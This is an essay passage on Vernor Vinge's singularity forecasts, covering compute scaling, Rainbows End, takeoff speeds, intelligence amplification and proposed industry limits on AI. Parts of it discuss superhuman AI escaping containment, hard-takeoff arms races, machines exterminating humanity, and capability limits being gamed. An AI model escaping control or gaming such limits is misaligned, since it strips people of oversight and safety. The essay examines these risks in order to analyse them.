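| Starting level | 10^3 | 10^3 |
| 2 times | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 4 times | 10^12 | 10^15 |
| 8 times | 10^24 | 10^21 |

The 2020 law is harsher than Murphy's Counterpoint at first, but milder by the third doubling. It requires a million times as much hardware for each doubling, while Murphy's Counterpoint requires the amount of hardware to be squared each time.

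Loss measures only part of what makes a model effective. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems. Test scores do reflect that stage. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) models the best attainable scores as an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a similar curve to reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points in the middle of such a curve, but fewer near the top. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) puts the gain for the largest models at one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.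 But some of that flattening comes from the test, since no model can score above 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the problem of ceilings by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. The best models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, while computing power grew exponentially, which fits a logarithmic rule. But they also found that a model's position on the scale tracks the logarithm of its time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete. By their formula, the time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. Ord's essay cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which together make a twelvefold increase. A 7.6-fold increase in time horizon from a twelvefold increase in input is far more than a logarithmic rule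 would give.

Whether Vinge was right depends on how effective software is measured, which he never specified, though he did say that by effective hardware he meant speed, bandwidth and memory capacity. He was roughly right if the measure is loss or the combined scale, but wrong if it is the length of task that a machine can finish, which is closer to what a customer pays for.

Vinge's scenario requires an early collapse in demand, but this has not happened even where returns have been poor. Ord explains that AI companies had a lot of room to increase their spending and thought the eventual benefits might be worth far more than the cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of threshold effects, in which a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. If so, a small, expensive improvement can be well worth buying. Companies can't quadruple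 their computing power every year forever, but they have done so for long enough to avoid an early collapse.

### Three long futures

Vinge also asked what would follow the Age of Failed Dreams if people survived the twenty-first century. He drew his answers on a graph with human population on one axis and technology on the other. According to the Long Now Foundation, he measured technology by the most powerful single energy source people had, and both scales are logarithmic. The line starts at 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people, passes through steam engines of one megawatt and a population of a billion, and reaches modern plants of 13 gigawatts. Neither axis shows time, so the whole human era appears at once, and the Black Death is barely visible.

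Vinge called the first future "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the doctrine of nuclear deterrence. Environmental stress drives nations back into confrontation, and the war takes one "bad afternoon". The survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he knew of no other threat where people had put so much genius into planning their own destruction. He thought fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget the period from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days.

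In the Golden Age, population falls peacefully to about three billion and everyone has a high standard of living. Vinge was hopeful because he thought people change quickly, within a generation, once they have information and can communicate. He thought that even in this future humanity would eventually become something greater, perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now.

The third future is the Wheel of Time, in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and people rebuild it. Archaeologists become important, along with "software dumpster divers" who recover lost programs. Vinge had used the idea in his 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, set thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving. In his notes, Vinge called the Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than the Golden Age but did not rank it against nuclear extinction. According to the foundation's summary, he called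 it the most probable of the three.

Arithmetic supports his doubts about the Golden Age. If the chance of a civilisation-wrecking disaster were only 0.1% a year, a society's chance of going 10,000 years without one would be less than 1 in 20,000. It gives no reason to expect a recovery. Vinge admitted that people know almost nothing about cycles of disaster and recovery, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

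### Longer lives and cheaper rockets

One of the two remedies Vinge proposed was research into longer, healthier lives. People who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal reason to care about that century, and eventually some of them would remember the distant past. He rejected the worry that very old people would deaden society, because nobody has yet met one who is still physically young. He compared the possible benefit to what early humans gained from having tribe members aged 35 to 65.

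The other remedy, which Vinge considered the best hope for long-term survival, was self-sufficient settlements off Earth. They would protect against a disaster on one planet and provide evidence about what endangers a civilization. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, as they have in Framingham, Massachusetts, but humanity has only one history to study. Settlements among the asteroids, and later around other stars, could provide thousands of histories and compare their experience by radio. Vinge acknowledged that a rocket cheap enough for settlers comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction, but he accepted the risk, which he hoped would be small and short-lived.

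The obstacle was the cost of launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit, which was $5,000 to $10,000 in 2007, about the same as in 1980. Vinge called talk of humans in space at such prices a "gold-plated sham", and he urged people to reject any major programme that did not first aim to cut them at least tenfold, to between $500 and $1,000. He suggested, among other things, that governments promise a launch company years of business if it met a set price.

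Launch prices have fallen since, but not by that much. According to New Space Economy, SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million in 2026 and the rocket can lift at most 22,000 kg to low orbit, or about $3,400 per kilogram. The larger Falcon Heavy costs roughly $1,400 per kilogram in Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, between a seventh and a quarter of the 2007 range before adjusting for inflation. SpaceX claims that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more. It has spent over $15 billion on the rocket, which The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* describes as a prerequisite for any future mission to Mars. Cheap launch was only Vinge's first condition, and nobody has yet built a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.

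## Rainbows End and whether people could steer the change

Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) describes what might be the last years before a singularity. He set it in San Diego in 2025, five years before his 2030 limit, and in 2008 he told Locus that it was "an entirely straightforward extrapolation" of trends that were still strong. He spent about five years writing it and worried that the news would make it look silly before he could hand it in. The plot is about who will control powerful new technologies. In talks from the same years, Vinge asked whether people could have any control over the singularity itself.

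### Robert Gu and the rabbit

Robert Gu is a famous poet and a cruel man who has had Alzheimer's disease for years. New treatments restore his mind and youth. According to *Rainbows End* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he regains his gift for cruelty but not for poetry, and turns out to be good at engineering. He has to retrain at Fairmont High, alongside teenagers and other rejuvenated old people. Tierney (2008), in *Technology That Outthinks Us*, gives the school's motto as "Trying hard not to become obsolete." Anyone in this world can look up a fact instantly, so pupils learn to search, analyse and find the right people to work with.

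In *Rainbows End*, people wear computers in their clothes, and contact lenses draw images over whatever they look at. The government controls a secure layer in every processor, which lets the Department of Homeland Security watch or take over any machine. It can, for instance, lock a bank robber inside a self-driving car and send the car to the police. The surveillance exists because small groups can now get weapons that could devastate a civilisation. No city has been lost for more than five years, which counts as good news.

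In *Rainbows End*, a company digitises the university library by destroying the books. Campus Technology's *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (2007) quotes the scene in which workers throw books into a shredder and thousands of tiny cameras photograph the scraps as they fly down a fabric tunnel. Software then matches the torn edges and rebuilds the pages. Elderly academics try to sabotage the project. They fail to save the books but delay the company long enough for a Chinese-backed rival to put the British Museum and its library on a single plastic card.

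The protest also provides cover for a break-in at a campus biology laboratory, where someone is developing a mass-persuasion technology called YGBM, for "You Gotta Believe Me". In a trial, its makers infected people at a football match with a modified virus, and an advertisement then made them buy a brand of nougat. Intelligence officers from Europe, Japan and India investigate, but the Indian officer, Alfred Vaz, secretly runs the project. He thinks peace now requires controlling people's minds as well as their machines.

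The officers use a hacker who appears to them as a rabbit. Rabbit discovers what Vaz is doing and wants YGBM for itself. Teenagers, pensioners and soldiers defeat both Vaz and Rabbit by sharing information over the open networks that Vaz fears.

Rabbit may be an emerging superhuman mind. The characters are so used to dealing with one another through avatars that few wonder whether a person is behind Rabbit, and those who do can't prove anything. Stewart Brand's review, "Vinge's Singular Vision" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2006), said a sequel would explore the question, but Vinge never published one.

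Vinge introduced the setting of *Rainbows End* in the novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001), which he later listed as an example of two routes to the singularity, Digital Gaia and the biomedical one. In "The Cookie Monster" (2003), workers at a technology company discover that they are software copies of people, and that someone keeps restarting them to get more work out of them.

### The novel's 2025 and the real one

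The novel's book shredder came close to predicting a real event. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup described in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* how the AI company Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Vinge had told Locus that shredding would solve one copyright problem, because afterwards "you still have only one copy". Alsup reasoned in much the same way, ruling that the scanning was fair use because each digital copy replaced a printed one that the company had paid for. The main difference from the novel is that Anthropic destroyed copies bought on the open market rather than a university's library.

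The novel's contact lenses have not arrived. When Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, checked its predictions ten years before the story is set, constant tracking and small online jobs already looked plausible, but overlaid reality did not yet exist. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a small display in one lens, but most people still looked at their phones. Medicine was further behind. The best Alzheimer's drugs of 2025 slowed the decline modestly, by about a quarter over 18 months in the main trial of lecanemab, and none could reverse the decline.

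Vinge's forecast was furthest off on artificial intelligence. In the novel, people take hard questions to networks of human experts, and three intelligence services cannot solve the mystery of a talking rabbit, a program that can pass for a person. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were putting questions to chatbots, and hardly anyone would have been surprised to learn that such a character was software. The error also bears on Vinge's hopes for steering the singularity, which depended on networks of people reaching it before machines did.

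### How fast it might happen

Those hopes also depended on how long the change would take. In a hard takeoff, superhuman intelligence arrives too quickly for people to plan during the transition, while a soft takeoff gives them years or decades. Vinge had already described these two cases, and a third in which no singularity happens, in *Singularity*, a 1998 online post. He gave figures in his 2003 notes on the 1993 essay, a 2005 talk to the Accelerating Change conference and the 2018 interview with Roland Berger.

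| Year | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| 2005 | Perhaps less than 100 hours | Years |
| 2018 | A few months, or a few hours | Years or decades |

A transition lasting three months fits neither of the 2003 definitions but counts as hard under the 2018 one. The 2018 definition is more useful because the critical period in recent scenarios such as *AI 2027* tends to last months.

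In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. One was malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. The other was the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals. He thought that if people built something as far beyond themselves as they were beyond other animals, it might outpace them in the same way. He told Orban that year that most of his peers disagreed.

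Neither example supports a takeoff in hours. Slammer was a tiny program that copied itself onto existing machines. Designing a better mind is a different kind of task and probably requires experiments that take time. Early humans outpaced other animals but still took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world. The comparison is a reason to expect new minds to be much faster than old ones, but it doesn't show whether the transition would take a week or a decade.

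Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. It would resemble an avalanche, with few warning signs and no time to respond, and it might even begin as a marketing success. The version he feared most was an arms race between two countries, each pursuing superhuman power through a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 2003 he wrote that such a race might squeeze decades' worth of espionage into the last few hours, with people giving up all control to "some very destructive goals".

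### Why Vinge did not trust bans or cages

In 1993 Vinge rejected forbidding the research as a response to such a danger, and he never changed his mind. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he said that governments would have a very hard time blocking the singularity, short of blowing up the world. He thought it somewhat more likely that they would pervert it to their own ends.

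He was equally doubtful that a superhuman machine could be kept locked up. He asked readers to imagine being the prisoner of jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every hour the jailers experience, the prisoner has about 114 years to plan an escape. He also thought that building rules into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the dangerous one.

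This last argument is weaker than it looks, because customers may prefer a machine they can rely on, just as they prefer a car with brakes. But Vinge's point holds if even one competitor is reckless, and in an arms race there might be several.

### Smarter people and larger crowds

Even if nobody could stop the change, people might still influence how it began. Vinge's main proposal was intelligence amplification (IA), which he thought was probably easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. In the 2005 talk he added that IA might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached, so that somebody would at least understand what was going on, even if IA didn't slow anything down.

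Vinge wanted people to practise working with computers. Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence* quotes his advice from 2008 to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, where they might develop a style of play unlike either partner's. He also admired a program by the artist Karl Sims that filled a screen with small abstract pictures and bred new ones from whichever the user picked. After 15 minutes, Vinge could make images that he liked as much as the best commercial art.

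Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that humans are the wrong creatures to enhance because they carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas engineers could design a machine without violent instincts. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge called the objection valid, apart from the joke. He had raised it himself in 1993, warning that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

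His answer in 2005 was to spread the benefits. Nobody could ban secret military research on IA, but governments could encourage public research, and the more people who gained from it, the less any small group would dominate. He also thought that humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual, and that networks could draw on this wisdom step by step. By 2010 he had added that IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could come gradually. That makes IA a poor defence against a hard takeoff, which was the danger he wanted protection from.

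The crowd became more important to Vinge over the next two years. In a 2011 talk to librarians, he hoped that people joined by computer networks could guide the other routes towards safe outcomes. In his 2012 talk on first movers, he thought there was a good chance that such networked groups would be the first superhuman intelligence. He had once looked down on crowdsourcing, but now he pointed out that the world already had seven billion machines able to pass the Turing test, meaning people. His best example was Foldit, an online game in which some players with no training in biology folded proteins better than molecular biologists.

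Vinge classified these group minds in notes for another talk in 2012. He sorted them by size, speed, purpose and form of government, and listed ways they could go wrong, from hijacking to misinformation. He thought that only a broad, good-natured public with good tools might give people who make things an edge over people who break them, and Wikipedia had made him more hopeful. But he also feared that governments might encourage a nationalist group mind, cut off from the rest of the network, which could then take over the policies it was meant to serve. This is Gannis's objection applied to a country instead of an enhanced individual.

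After the first-movers talk, a man in the audience asked how the crowd would reduce the risks from AI, IA and Digital Gaia. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because the difficulty of the question was one reason people needed a group mind. He described the group mind as a tool for looking at more possibilities and more remedies. Digital Gaia scared him the most, because it might make the physical world about as stable as the financial markets, and he had no idea how to fix those. His answer is partly fair, because nobody can say in advance what a greater intelligence will think of. But it gives no reason to believe that the crowd would find a remedy in time, or that anyone building a dangerous machine would listen.

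### The Cambrian explosion and the backup

For years Vinge had compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. In 2010 he said a better comparison might be the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex life appeared within millions of years. He thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades, with many kinds of mind instead of one.

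The new comparison is more hopeful because a change that took decades would be a soft takeoff, and because a world with many kinds of mind has no single winner. Vinge saw that this depended on the first movers, who might prevent the others from developing. He took some comfort that people and their early enhancements would be first movers themselves, and could keep up with events for a while and perhaps influence them.

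He also argued that machines would have a reason to keep people around. In the 2007 Long Now talk he called humans a "fallback and backup", because they can function without massive connectivity. In 2010 he added that higher forms of life depend on simpler ones and that machines may never overcome some of their weaknesses. Even if they did, in his view, they could still suffer disasters, and humans are "the all-purpose backup".

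Even if this argument is right, it guarantees humans little, because a backup can be small. Botanists keep seeds in a frozen vault in case a crop fails, and plant them only if it does. A machine that valued humans as insurance might preserve a few thousand of them, in whatever conditions suited it, and would have no further use for them once it had built a sturdier backup. The argument also doesn't cover a machine that acts before it has thought the matter through. Vinge said "About four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it.

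### Teams and crowds since 2012

Protein folding turned out to be a discouraging example for crowdsourcing. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them, without players. People had been valuable because machines were still poor at the task, and they lost that advantage less than ten years after Vinge's talk.

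Experiments on smaller teams suggest the same thing. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved results when the human was better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, adding a human will worsen results in more and more tasks as AI improves.

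These results are limited evidence against Vinge's hope. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the teams did better at creating things than at making decisions. Vinge also had in mind a much closer partnership, with answers arriving as quickly as memories. Most importantly, steering machines doesn't require outperforming them. A supervisor who understands chess can notice that a machine is cheating without being able to play better than it does. Vinge's hope can survive if machines surpass people at particular tasks, but it fails if people can no longer follow what the machines are doing.

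### Agreed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different way of keeping people in control on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become and to require safeguards before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. This gives IA a role Vinge would have liked, since making people smarter would also allow smarter machines.

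In their proposal, Altman and Brockman accept most of Vinge's case against bans. A company that held back alone would fall behind its rivals, so they want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Whether a shared limit can hold depends largely on whether anyone can detect cheating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where tests are hard to hide, and they stopped. France and China did not sign and kept testing for years, which is the outcome Vinge predicted for any ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly kept making them.

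AI is harder to monitor than atmospheric explosions, and its developers don't yet agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss. Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, replied within days that perplexity would be easy to game and would leave out what models gain from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has also adopted some restraints without waiting for an agreement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and postponed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days, about as long as the entire hard takeoff Vinge described in 2003, before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Vinge's argument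 does not rule out delays this short, because they sacrifice little of the advantage that he thought nobody would give up.
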